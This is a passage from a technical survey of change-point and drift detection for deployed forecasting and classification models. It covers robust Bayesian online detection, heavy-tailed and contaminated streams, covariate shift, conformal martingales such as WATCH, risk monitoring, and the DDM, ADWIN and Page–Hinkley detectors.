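Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, left the outliers in the data. They define a run length of 0 as a run that begins with the current reading, and standard BOCPD made this the most probable run length 145 times. If each of these counts as an alarm, the false discovery rate (the share of declared changes that aren't real) is above 90 percent. A more careful rule, which finds the most probable sequence of changes in the data as a whole, still mislabelled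 eight outliers as changes, a false discovery rate above 40 percent.

The robust version of BOCPD declared no false changes, and its squared prediction error was 10 percent lower than the standard version's. The rates of false changes depend on which jumps one accepts as real, but the robust version's changes match those Fearnhead and Rigaill had found with a different method. The robust version also used a much flatter prior for the noise than the standard version did. With that prior, the standard version would have declared even more changes.

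### Limiting what one reading can do

In standard BOCPD, a reading x adds log f(x) to the logarithm of a run's weight, where f is the density that the run's forecast gave to the reading. This logarithm falls without limit as the reading becomes less probable. Knoblauch and colleagues replace it with

f(x)^β / β − 1/(1 + β) × ∫ f(z)^(1+β) dz

where β is a small positive number. The first term can't fall below zero, so even a practically impossible reading costs a run only a limited amount. The integral doesn't depend on the reading and counts against forecasts that are very narrow. This score comes from the β-divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. As β approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary log-density plus a constant.

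The table applies the score with β = 0.15 to the earlier example, in which the old run predicts N(0, 1), a new regime predicts N(0, 101) and the hazard is 1/250.

| Reading | Odds in standard BOCPD | Odds with β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 to 1 against a change | 66 to 1 against |
| 5 | 95 to 1 for a change | 9 to 1 against |
| 10 | More than 10¹⁸ to 1 for a change | 4.5 to 1 against |

With these settings, no single reading can bring the odds against a change below about 4 to 1. If the level has jumped to 10 and the second reading is also 10, the odds become about 57 to 1 for a change. If the second reading is 0, the odds that a new regime began with the outlier drop below one in a thousand.

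Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, for Bayesian linear regression in general, engineers can choose β and the hazard so that a single reading, whatever its value, never makes a change more probable than no change. The theorem requires the variance of the forecasts to stay above a minimum, because the integral grows as a forecast narrows. It also covers only one outlier at a time, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a faulty sensor reports 10 for several hours, since those readings look just like a new regime.

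A second β protects the estimates within each run from outliers. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a reading at distance d from the estimated mean gets the weight e^(−βd²/2). Its pull on the estimate is d times that weight, which is largest at d = 1/√β and then declines, whereas in an ordinary average the pull keeps growing with distance. With β = 0.05, roughly the starting value for the well data, the pull is largest at about 4.5 standard deviations.

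A more familiar remedy is to assume that the noise follows a Student's t distribution, whose heavy tails make extreme readings more likely. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because the odds of a change depend on the ratio between an outlier's density under the old run and its density under the prior for a new regime, and heavy tails raise both. On two stretches of the well data, BOCPD with t-distributed noise (five degrees of freedom) favoured a change as soon as an outlier appeared, just as it did with normal noise.

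The benefit of heavy tails depends on the prior. In the example above, the prior for a new regime is already so wide that heavy-tailed noise hardly alters it. Replacing the normal noise with a t distribution of the same scale and five degrees of freedom raises the reading needed for even odds from 4.0 to about 8.4. This helps, but an outlier of 10 still makes a change more likely than not. Knoblauch and colleagues also object that the t distribution makes outliers part of what the model describes, so that 1 percent of the readings can greatly inflate the variance of its forecasts. They add that it suits only symmetric, continuous data, whereas the β-divergence also works for counts.

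Outliers become a bigger problem as the number of series grows. If 29 sensors each have an outlier on one day in 100, independently of one another, about a quarter of all days contain at least one. Knoblauch and colleagues analysed a year of daily nitrogen oxide levels from 29 stations in London. The robust version of BOCPD found one change, at the introduction of the congestion charge on 17 February 2003. They put the false discovery rate of the standard version above 90 percent, assuming there were no other real changes that year.

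In the London data, the protection seems to have come almost entirely from the run-length weights. As it runs, the algorithm tunes both values of β to reduce its forecast errors. After the first step, the β for the estimates fell to 10⁻¹⁰, the lowest value the program allowed, which practically turns off that part of the protection.

### A faster version

With the β-divergence, the estimates for each run no longer have an exact formula. The program has to approximate them for every run length it keeps, which took about half a second per reading on the well data. Altamirano and colleagues avoid this by fitting each run with a weighted form of the Hyvärinen score. If s(x) is the model's data score and w(x) is the weight, a reading contributes the loss

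w(x) s(x)² + 2 × d/dx [ w(x) s(x) ]

With w = 1 everywhere, this is twice the Hyvärinen score. The method is called diffusion score matching. For a normal model with standard deviation 1, the weight is

w(x) = 1 / (1 + (x − m)²)

where m is a fixed reference value for the mean. A reading 10 standard deviations from m gets a weight of 1/101. For a broad family of distributions, the loss is quadratic in the model's parameters, so a normal prior leads to a normal posterior that the program can update with a few additions and multiplications. On the well data, the method found almost the same changes as the β-divergence version in about a tenth of the time.

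Altamirano and colleagues prove a limit on how far one reading can distort a run's estimates. The proof doesn't limit how strongly one reading can favour a change, because the run-length weights still use each reading's ordinary density. The evidence on false alarms comes from experiments. In one, the researchers moved three isolated readings by up to 40 units. Their weighted method didn't flag these outliers as changes, but standard BOCPD and an unweighted version of their method did.

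In their experiments, Altamirano and colleagues also set the reference value by fitting the model to the whole series, which a live detector couldn't do because it wouldn't yet have the later readings. They report that the results weren't very sensitive to this choice. A bad reference value could still matter, though, since readings far from it get little weight even if they belong to a new regime.

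Each series in their main simulation had 600 readings and six changes, and 2 percent of the readings were outliers. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Share of declared changes that were real | Share of real changes found | Distance from the true change (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion score matching | 0.907 | 0.883 | 1.64 |
| Standard BOCPD | 0.600 | 0.833 | 1.05 |

Standard BOCPD thus declared about three false changes per series, and the robust method about one in every two series. The last column measures how far the declared change lies from the true one, not how long the detector took to declare it. A detector could declare a change 50 readings late and still date it perfectly, so the column can't show whether Altamirano and colleagues are right to conclude that robustness causes no delay. The difference of 0.6 steps could also be due to chance, since the standard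 deviation for standard BOCPD was 1.5 steps across only ten runs.

### A false tweet and a real collapse

On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. (Altamirano and colleagues give the date as 17 April.) The Dow Jones index fell by about 150 points in seconds and then recovered. On minute-by-minute data for that day, standard BOCPD flagged three changes, while the robust method flagged none.

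The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was a lasting change. Altamirano and colleagues ran both methods on the daily values of Bitcoin and FTT, the exchange's token, and the methods detected the break at the same time. This is some evidence that the robust method can react promptly, but it comes from a single series of events in which the change was very large.

During the first minute of the flash crash, nobody could have told from the index alone whether the fall would last. Later readings distinguish a break from an outlier, so a detector that ignores isolated outliers has to wait for at least one more reading, which takes a day on daily data. Whether the wait matters depends on the detector's purpose. A trader may want to know about a sudden fall even if it lasts two minutes, while a forecaster trained on months of data would gain little from restarting after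 such a brief fall.

### How much delay is unavoidable

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, published in June 2026, gives limits on how quickly any detector can find a change when some readings are corrupt. In its model, each reading comes from the current regime with probability at least 1 − ε, and otherwise can come from any distribution. The detector must keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α.

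The delay depends on the size of the jump in the mean, κ, measured relative to the scale of the noise, and on the tails of the uncorrupted readings. The table covers tails that fall off exponentially with order θ (θ = 2 for a normal distribution) and heavier tails with only v finite moments (v = 2 if only the variance is finite). It omits constant factors and uses n for the number of readings before the change.

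| Jump κ | Delay with exponential tails | Delay with v finite moments |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | No reliable detection | No reliable detection |
| Moderate | log(n/α) / κ² | log(n/α) / κ² |
| Large | log(n/α) / κ^θ | log(n/α) / (v log κ) |
| Very large | log(n/α) / log(1/ε) | log(n/α) / log(1/ε) |

If 1 percent of readings are corrupt and the rest are assumed only to have finite variance, a jump in the mean of less than 0.07 standard deviations can stay undetectable no matter how many readings are collected. Suppose that after a real change, one reading in 100 lands seven standard deviations higher than it used to, which raises the mean by 0.07 standard deviations. Corrupt readings could have produced the same pattern before the change, so the data would look the same throughout. A jump can also be too small to detect if it comes before there are enough readings to establish the old level.

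For moderate jumps, the delay has the same form as with clean, normally distributed data, so resisting outliers need not add much delay. Large jumps take longer to detect than they would with clean data, where a shift four times as large takes about a sixteenth of the time. When only the variance is finite, increasing the shift from 2 to 8 standard deviations reduces the delay only by a factor of three, because even uncorrupted readings are sometimes extreme.

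Beyond a certain size (about 10 in this example), a larger jump isn't detected any sooner. The delay then depends on how many extreme readings in a row could be corrupt. If 1 percent of readings are corrupt, the probability of three corrupt readings in a row is one in a million. For n = 10,000 and α = 1 percent, the formula in the last row also gives three readings. The capped CUSUM had a similar delay after a jump of 10 standard deviations.

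*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* also provides a detector whose delay matches these limits up to constants and a factor of log n. The detector compares the start of the stream with the most recent readings, using the median for short windows and a more elaborate robust mean for long ones. The constants matter in practice. At reading 1,000, with ε = 1 percent and α = 5 percent, the shortest window it can use has 17 readings, and at least nine of them must come from the new regime before their median reflects it. Engineers must also specify ε and how heavy the tails are.

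An earlier detector, from Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy's *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (2023), needs no estimate of ε. It requires only that the variance be below a known limit and that the mean lie in a known range. The detector moves its estimate of the mean a small step towards each new reading, and treats any reading beyond a certain distance from that estimate as if it were at that distance. It raises an alarm if it can split the readings since the last alarm into two parts whose confidence intervals for the mean don't overlap. The paper's theorem limits the expected share of alarms that are false. In a stream without any change, every alarm is false, so the same limit applies to the probability of raising any alarm.

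This guarantee holds for any distribution that meets the assumptions, including distributions of many-dimensional data, but the constants in the proof are very conservative. With a standard deviation of 1 and a range of 10 for the mean, the first step moves the estimate only 2/4,801 of the way to the reading. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy recommend other constants in practice. They acknowledge that specialised detectors do better on yes/no data and on single series with light tails.

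### Busy hours that follow one another

Correlated errors can make a run of ordinary readings look like a break, even without outliers. When one busy hour follows another, CUSUM treats the second error as independent evidence, although it partly repeats the first.

Suppose the correlation between errors in successive hours is 0.5 and halves with each additional hour between them. Each error still has a standard deviation of 1, but the variance of a long sum of errors is three times what it would be if they were independent. With a threshold of 5, the mean time to false alarm falls from 938 hours to a few dozen. Capping the readings doesn't help, because none of them is extreme.

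The engineers could raise the threshold to about 15, which would restore the 938 hours but increase the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10 hours to about 25. They could also remove the correlation by subtracting half of the previous error from each new one. This leaves independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.87 but halves the lasting part of the shift, so a CUSUM designed for the result also takes about 25 hours. Both methods are slower because correlated readings contain less information about a change in the average level.

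A change in an input's effect is different. Suppose the number of requests varies independently from hour to hour and its effect on load changes. The resulting forecast errors rise and fall with the requests, while the background noise drifts slowly. Subtracting half of the previous hour's values from both the requests and the load removes much of the noise and little of the signal. In this example, this gives a detector about two thirds more evidence per hour than it would get with independent noise of the same size.

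Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors*, build this subtraction into a Bayesian regression. An autoregressive error is a weighted sum of earlier errors plus fresh noise, and their method estimates the weights from the stream. For each new batch of readings, it compares four possibilities: nothing has changed, the regression coefficients have changed, the variance of the fresh noise has changed, or both have. In the simulations, if the coefficients have changed, the method reduces the weight of its earlier information about them to a thousandth. This nearly restarts the model, but only the part that changed.

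They first tested the method on streams without a change, with 50 inputs and errors that depended on the previous 50. They counted an alarm when the probability that the coefficients or the variance had changed was above one half. There were no false alarms in 200 streams of 2,000 readings or in 200 of 10,000, and two in 200 streams of 50,000, both for the variance.

Jeong and colleagues then compared their method with FOCuS and with fxmonitor, a detector based on parameter scores, in 16 scenarios with four or ten changes. Their method found about 99 percent of the changes, counting those it classified as the wrong kind. FOCuS did well in several scenarios but missed many changes in others, and fxmonitor generally found fewer changes and took longer.

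Jeong and colleagues set every detector's thresholds on correlated streams without a change, so that at most 5 percent of those streams triggered an alarm. The effect of ignoring correlation would therefore appear as missed or late detections, and this comparison doesn't measure how many false alarms it causes. The design also favoured their method in that every change fell exactly between two batches. The method evaluates the data only at the end of each batch of 250 readings, so even its fastest detection would take about ten days on hourly data.

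The method detected 98 percent of the changes in variance when it could reset the coefficients and the variance separately, but only 17 percent when Jeong and colleagues forced it to reset them together. To adapt to the new noise level, it would then have had to discard nearly all its information about the coefficients, which were still correct.

The method assumes that the pattern of correlation never changes. This is a limitation because a break can look like correlation. If independent readings with standard deviation 1 shift by one standard deviation halfway through a series, the correlation between neighbouring readings over the whole series is 0.2. A model that includes this correlation in the noise will be slower to detect the break.

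Jeong and colleagues also applied the method to the volatility of Bitcoin in 191,183 half-hour intervals from January 2015 to November 2025, after subtracting a fixed weekly pattern estimated from 2014 data. The method signalled a change in the regression coefficients only twice, in the four-week batches beginning on 13 May 2021 and 26 September 2024, and it grouped its alarms for the variance into eight episodes. No labels exist to check these dates. The weights on earlier errors had small peaks at lags of 24 and 48 hours, which suggests that a daily cycle remained after the subtraction.

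## A change in inputs that needs no restart

Outliers and correlated errors can trigger alarms even though the regime hasn't changed. A covariate shift such as the advertising campaign is a real change, but the forecaster may not need retraining.

### The same disk, filled differently

Suk and Kpotufe (2025), in *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees*, designed an experiment with a change in inputs that needs no restart. Their model, a one-class support vector machine, uses only normal data to learn a boundary and rejects any new point outside it as an outlier. A company might use one to spot malicious traffic from household devices when it has no examples of future attacks.

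The model first turns each point x into a long vector φ(x) of length 1. The inner product of two such vectors equals the similarity of the two points, which here is

K(x, x′) = e^(−|x − x′|²/2)

Identical points have a similarity of 1, points one unit apart 0.61, and points two units apart 0.14. All the vectors lie on a sphere, and those of the normal data occupy one patch. The model cuts off this patch with a flat surface, defined by a direction w and an offset ρ, and accepts a point if w·φ(x) is at least ρ. The margin is the surface's distance from the centre of the sphere, ρ/|w|. A larger margin means a smaller patch and so a tighter boundary around the data.

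The exact vectors have infinitely many entries, so Suk and Kpotufe approximate them with sines and cosines of random frequencies. Their learner, SONAR, adjusts w and ρ after every observation. If it accepts the point, the margin grows slightly. If it rejects the point, it moves w towards φ(x) and lowers ρ, which loosens the boundary. A setting λ, which was 1 percent in this experiment, limits the share of normal points that the fully fitted model rejects.

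SONARC adds a change detector to this learner. Alongside the main learner it runs copies that start afresh every 2, 4, 8, 16 observations and so on, up to about the length of the stream. It compares the main learner's w and ρ with the values w_m and ρ_m that each copy had reached just before its latest fresh start, and it restarts everything if

|w − w_m|² + (ρ − ρ_m)² ≥ C log(T) log(1/δ) / 2^m

Here 2^m is the number of observations the copy learned from, T is the length of the stream, δ is the allowed probability of error and C is a constant. If the best boundary stays the same, the main learner and all the copies approach the same values, and those that have seen more data get closer to them. The threshold can therefore be lower for copies that have run longer. Suk and Kpotufe prove that, if C is large enough, an alarm means with probability 1 − δ that the best values of w and ρ have changed.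 This holds even if the distribution of the data changes in ways that don't affect those values.

The experiment had two phases of 5,000 points each. Suk and Kpotufe drew points from a two-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and kept those inside the unit disk. For the second phase they moved the distribution's centre from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0). Because the disk cuts off most of the distribution, the average of the remaining points moves only to about (0.17, 0), or a third of their standard deviation. The points still fill the same disk, so the learner has practically the same boundary to find.

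For comparison, Suk and Kpotufe also restarted SONAR with MDFocus, a version of FOCuS that monitors several series at once for changes in the average of the raw data. For each detector, they simulated streams with no change from each of the two phases and chose the most sensitive threshold that gave no alarm.

MDFocus raised one alarm and SONARC raised none. With either detector, the learner wrongly rejected three in 10,000 points. But the restarted learner had to build up its margin again, and until it has done so, its boundary can be too loose and let outliers through. The simulated data contained no outliers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would get through.

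Suk and Kpotufe set the thresholds using data from the second phase, which gave both detectors an advantage that a live detector wouldn't have. The boundary also isn't perfectly constant, because a model that may reject 1 percent of the points will fit a slightly different boundary when the points concentrate elsewhere. When SONARC detects no change, that shows only that the boundary moved by less than the threshold.

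A detector that never raised an alarm would have passed this test too. In another experiment, however, the data formed two clusters that jumped to random positions nine times. SONARC detected 8.85 of the nine changes on average and MDFocus detected all nine, and both did nearly as well as a learner that restarted at exactly the right times. The evidence from real data is weaker, because Suk and Kpotufe chose the largest threshold that gave at least one alarm on readings from a water circulation system. The 1.6 restarts per run therefore don't show that SONARC restarts only when it needs to.

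### A straight line through a curve

The boundary of the disk still holds after the inputs change because the model can represent it wherever the points lie. If a model is misspecified, a change in the inputs alone can do as much harm as concept drift.

Suppose y always equals x², and a regression fits a straight line. While x is uniform on (0, 1), the covariance of x and y and the variance of x are both 1/12, so the best slope is 1. The averages of y and x are 1/3 and 1/2, so the intercept is −1/6. If x then becomes uniform on (1, 2), the same calculation gives the line 3x − 13/6.

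| Line | Inputs | Mean error (y minus forecast) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.0056 |
| x − 1/6 | (1, 2) | 1 | 1.34 |
| 3x − 13/6 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.0056 |
| 3x − 13/6 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.34 |

The squared error of the old line rises by a factor of 241, although P(y|x) never changed. A detector that monitors the errors or the parameter scores will raise an alarm, just as it would after a software upgrade. The forecaster would have this problem if load rose faster than the number of requests, because a line fitted to ordinary traffic would forecast too little load throughout the campaign.

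A regression that includes x² as an input fits both intervals without error, so the same change in the inputs does not reduce its accuracy. With noisy data, even this correct model needs some observations from the new range. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the model is fitted to 1,000 observations on (0, 1). The typical forecast error from estimation alone is about 0.05 on that interval but 0.93 at x = 2.

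Whether the move from (0, 1) to (1, 2) counts as a break therefore depends on the model and on what the engineers intend to do about it. If they want to know whether someone has changed the software, the alarm is false whichever model they use. If they want accurate forecasts from a straight line, the alarm is right, and refitting the line works as long as the inputs stay in the new range. But if the inputs move back and forth, say between weekdays and weekends, each restart deletes a line the forecaster will soon need again. Adding x² to the model would remove both the errors and the alarms.

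### Tests for breaks when the regressors change

Changing inputs can also cause false alarms in a regression whose form is correct. Economists have long tested whether the coefficients of a regression changed at some unknown date in a finished series. For every possible date, the test measures how much better separate fits before and after that date describe the data than a single fit does. A common version, SupF, compares the largest of these values with a threshold from published tables.

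The theory behind those thresholds assumes that the distribution of the regressors, the economists' name for the inputs, stays the same. Hansen (2000) showed in *Testing for structural change in conditional models* that when this distribution changes, so do the distributions of SupF and three related statistics. A change in P(x) may then push a statistic above its threshold even if the coefficients are constant.

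Suppose the forecaster has one coefficient, for the number of requests, and the swings in traffic become five times as large halfway through the series. The quiet first half then contains only 4 percent of the information about the coefficient. As the candidate date moves through that half, the small amount of information preceding it grows by a large factor, so the test's values at different dates are less correlated than they would be with steady traffic. This makes the largest value more likely to be high. If the test searches the middle 70 percent of a long series, a threshold meant to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time gives one about 8 percent of the time.

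Hansen's remedy is the fixed regressor bootstrap. The analyst keeps the observed inputs, including any change in them, and simulates many series of targets with no break in the coefficients. Running the test on each simulated series shows how high the statistic gets with these inputs when the coefficients stay constant. The analyst then sets the threshold at, for example, the value that only 5 percent of the simulated statistics exceed. This threshold is correct in large samples.

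The problem can arise even if a model has no outside inputs. O'Reilly and Whelan, in *Testing Parameter Stability*, point to autoregressive models, which forecast a series from its own past values. If the noise becomes more variable, so do the past values that serve as inputs. A forecaster that uses the previous hour's load can have this problem.

The bootstrap corrects the threshold but not the model. In the y = x² example, the slope of the best-fitting line does rise from 1 to 3, so the test would still find a break even with the correct threshold.

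### Betting that something has changed

A detector for a deployed model tests again after every observation, so it can't use a threshold meant for a single test. One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The odds are fair, so if nothing has changed, the gambler's expected wealth after the next bet equals their current wealth, whatever their strategy. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

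If the claim is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. A detector that raises an alarm at 100 dollars therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs. (CUSUM's likelihood ratios are fair bets too, since they average 1 in the old regime.)

A conformal martingale bets on ranks, so it needs no model of the noise. The detector compares the size of the latest forecast error with errors from a stable period, and the p-value is roughly the share of errors that are at least as large. If 99 earlier errors are available and two of them are larger than the new one, the p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03, with a random number deciding where. As long as nothing changes, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A gambler who expects unusually large errors can bet on small p-values and multiply the wealth by

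1.5 − p

which averages 1 if nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and one of 0.9 by 0.6. Since no observation can multiply it by more than 1.5, reaching 100 dollars takes at least 12 observations, and a single outlier can't trigger an alarm.

However, this kind of detector reacts to the advertising campaign. Suppose a fifth of the hours in the stable period were busy, and errors were always larger in busy hours than in quiet ones. During the campaign, half the hours are busy. The forecaster is as good in each kind of hour as before, but large errors are now more common. A gambler who always bets on small p-values will reach 100 dollars after about two days.

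*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by weighting each earlier observation in proportion to the density ratio, which is the density of its inputs now divided by their density in the stable period. In the example, busy hours have become 2.5 times as common, so an earlier busy hour gets a weight of 2.5. Quiet hours have gone from 80 percent to 50 percent, so each gets a weight of 0.625. If a new busy hour's error exceeds half of the earlier busy-hour errors, its p-value without weights is about 0.10, because 10 percent of all earlier errors were larger. With weights it is 0.25. Over the campaign as a whole, all p-values are equally likely again, so the gambler has no profitable bet.

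WATCH estimates the density ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a 75% probability of being new, the estimated ratio for that input is 75/25 = 3. WATCH starts weighting by this ratio only after a second martingale, computed from the inputs alone, provides evidence that the inputs have changed.

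The second martingale also helps diagnose alarms from the main one. If the inputs look the same as before, WATCH attributes the alarm to concept drift. If the inputs have changed, it reports a covariate shift too extreme to adapt to. This rule would give the wrong diagnosis if the engineers installed the upgrade during the campaign. The classifier can also cause an alarm by estimating the density ratio badly, because the guarantee on false alarms assumes that the ratio is exactly right.

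Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a survey of medical spending, using a neural network that forecast ranges meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. After 500 of 3,000 observations, they changed the mix of people in the data. The ordinary ranges then contained the true value more often than before, so the change was harmless, but the unweighted martingale still raised an alarm. It can grow when errors become unusually small, because small errors produce large p-values. WATCH narrowed the ranges so that they still contained the true value about 90 percent of the time, and it raised no alarm. These results are averages over 200 runs.

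In a second experiment, Prinster and colleagues brightened some of the photographs that an image classifier received. Each setting had five runs.

| Strength of brightening | Unchanged photographs | Unweighted martingale | WATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | No alarm | No alarm |
| Level 1 | More than 50% | Alarm | No alarm |
| Level 3 | 40% | Alarm | Some reaction, no alarm |
| Level 5 | 30% | Alarm | Alarm |

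Weighting works only if the old and new inputs overlap. When x moves from (0, 1) to (1, 2), the stable period contains no observations in the new range, so no weights can correct for the change. WATCH also assumes that each new observation doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones. Prinster and colleagues added this condition after finding a counterexample to the first versions of their theorem. It holds in their covariate-shift setting, where observations are independent, but not for correlated hourly load.

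### Alarms only when the errors rise

WATCH tests whether a change in the inputs can explain the new errors. Another approach is to test directly whether the model has become worse, regardless of the cause. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, do this by monitoring the model's risk, which is its expected loss (for example, its error rate).

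Before deployment, they calculate an upper limit U for the risk from a sample the model hasn't trained on. During deployment, they calculate a lower limit L for the risk on the new data and update it as true labels arrive. They raise an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

The method sets L so that it is unlikely ever to exceed the true risk. U is also unlikely to be too low, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is small. A change counts as harmless if the risk stays within the tolerance, however much the inputs change.

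If the error rate is 20 percent on a sample of 1,000, U is about 22.5 percent. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, L must exceed 27.5 percent. An increase to 26 percent exceeds the tolerance, but the test will probably never detect it, because U allows for uncertainty about the old error rate.

How harmful a change in inputs is to a model can't be judged from how large the change looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, with the alarm's tolerance set at 10 percentage points. Of three distortions (motion blur, an added zigzag line and a shift of the digit's position), only the shift in position, which looks the mildest to a person, consistently caused an alarm. They also added fog to photographs given to a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently caused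 the sets to miss the true label too often.

They also tested unweighted conformal martingales on two slow changes in the mix of classes. One change was harmless and the other made the model substantially worse, but the martingales behaved much the same for both. If the data had already changed when monitoring began, the martingales didn't detect the change, because every new observation resembled the ones before it. WATCH reduces this problem by using a sample from before deployment.

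Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with the risk test on concept drift in three data sets. They gave both methods the same limit on false alarms, either a 1 percent chance of ever raising one or a mean time to false alarm of 20,000 observations. The table shows the average detection delay in observations.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk test, 1% limit | WATCH, mean of 20,000 | Risk test, mean of 20,000 |
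|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the 1 percent limit, WATCH was three to five times as fast, probably in part because the risk test then uses the model's average performance since monitoring began. If the error rate was 10 percent for 1,000 hours and then rises to 30 percent, that average takes another 333 hours to reach 15 percent. For the other limit, the risk test in effect starts a new test at every observation, so old good results can't offset a recent decline. The gap nearly disappears on two of the three data sets, but the computation grows with the square of the stream's length. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, find that their own risk-based detector has a shorter expected delay when the increase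 in risk is larger, so it detects the most harmful changes fastest.

The risk test requires a loss with a known maximum. Squared forecast error has none, but the engineers could monitor how often the load exceeds the number of machines they had ready. The test also requires true labels, which are expensive for many models. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number needed by having a second model guess the labels of additional inputs. Suppose the error rate on these unlabelled inputs is 12 percent according to the guesses. On a small labelled sample, it is 15 percent according to the guesses and 20 percent according to the true labels. Adding the 5-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 17 percent. This correction removes the bias however bad the second model is, though bad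 guesses make the estimate noisier.

In their experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs arrived at each step. For an image classifier under increasing noise, the average risk since the start crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with the guessed labels and at about step 800 without them. For a language model answering questions, the risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with the guessed labels and about step 530 without them. Better guesses shortened the delay further, with the average alarm at step 450 when the large model GPT-4.1 was the labeller, compared with 509 for a small open model. The default settings allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make these delays longer.

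The methods make different demands on the data.

| Method | True labels for new data | Density ratios | Overlap of old and new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WATCH | For every observation it tests | Estimated as it runs | Required |
| Risk test | For a sample, possibly with a delay | Not needed | Not needed |
| Risk test with guessed labels | For a smaller sample | Not needed | Not needed |

A restart may be the wrong response even when an alarm is correct and the model has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated points whose class depends on whether they lie near the centre of a circle or near its rim. At first, the rim points came only from an arc on the right, and a logistic regression could separate the classes with a straight line. Then the points spread around the whole rim. The rule that assigns the classes stayed the same, but the old line now misclassified nearly a third of all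 points, and the risk test raised an alarm after a small number of observations. No straight line can separate the centre of a circle from its entire rim. A logistic regression restarted on only the new points would find no useful direction and would be wrong about half the time, so the engineers would do better to keep the old line until they have a model that can draw a curve.

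## Drift detectors on eleven classification streams

A classifier's prediction is either right or wrong, so its errors form a stream of zeros and ones. Many detectors in stream-mining software monitor that stream. They compare recent errors with earlier ones, so unlike the risk test, they need no sample from before deployment.

### Three ways to monitor an error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) comes from *Learning with Drift Detection* by Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004). After i predictions, let p be the share that were wrong and s = √(p(1 − p)/i) its standard deviation. As long as nothing changes, a classifier that keeps learning should make fewer errors, so p + s falls. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and it has two levels:

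warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

alarm: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

DDM starts storing incoming items when it issues a warning, and trains a new model on them if the error rate reaches the alarm level. If the error rate falls before reaching that level, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of its first 1,000 predictions wrong, and p + s is then at its lowest. Then p_min is 10 percent and s_min is 0.95 percentage points, so the warning level is 11.90 percent and the alarm level is 12.85 percent. The data then change, and the classifier starts getting 30 percent of its predictions wrong.

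| Items since the change | Errors in total | p | s | p + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.00% | 0.95% | 10.95% |
| 50 | 115 | 10.95% | 0.96% | 11.92% |
| 100 | 130 | 11.82% | 0.97% | 12.79% |
| 110 | 133 | 11.98% | 0.97% | 12.96% |

The warning comes after about 50 items and the alarm after about 104, so the new model starts with about 54 items. Gama and colleagues describe the alarm level as 99 percent confidence, but the false-alarm risk over a long stream can be much higher than 1 percent because DDM checks for drift after every item, and p has to rise by only about two standard deviations, since s is also on the left-hand side of the alarm condition.

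Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from having to guess how fast their data change. Their detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and considers cutting it into an older part of n0 items and a newer part of n1. It discards the older part if the two error rates differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) )

where n = n0 + n1 and m = n0n1/n. If the errors are independent and their rate is constant, the probability of a cut at any one step is at most δ.

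Page–Hinkley is closely related to CUSUM but estimates the old error rate as it runs. Instead of the log-likelihood ratio, it adds 1 for a wrong prediction or 0 for a correct one, minus the error rate so far and a small allowance.

The table shows how long each detector takes to detect a jump in the error rate from 10 to 30 percent, ignoring noise. ADWIN uses δ = 0.002. Page–Hinkley uses an allowance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50, and its sum starts at zero.

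| Detector | Delay after 1,000 stable items | Delay after 10,000 stable items |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 104 | 308 |
| ADWIN | 225 | 215 |
| Page–Hinkley | 294 | 260 |

These settings aren't equally strict, so the table doesn't show which detector is best. It does show that a long stable regime makes DDM slower, because the old results hold down the average. A variant called RDDM discards old results for this reason, as Khan and Sadaoui explain. ADWIN avoids the problem by comparing new items directly with old ones.

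All three detectors need the true label of every item, so late labels delay the alarm.

These detectors can also miss a change when the classifier keeps learning. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) simulates a steadily rotating boundary between two classes. The error rate falls even as the boundary moves, because the classifier is catching up with it. A detector that signals drift only when the error rate rises would miss this change.

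### Blind resets

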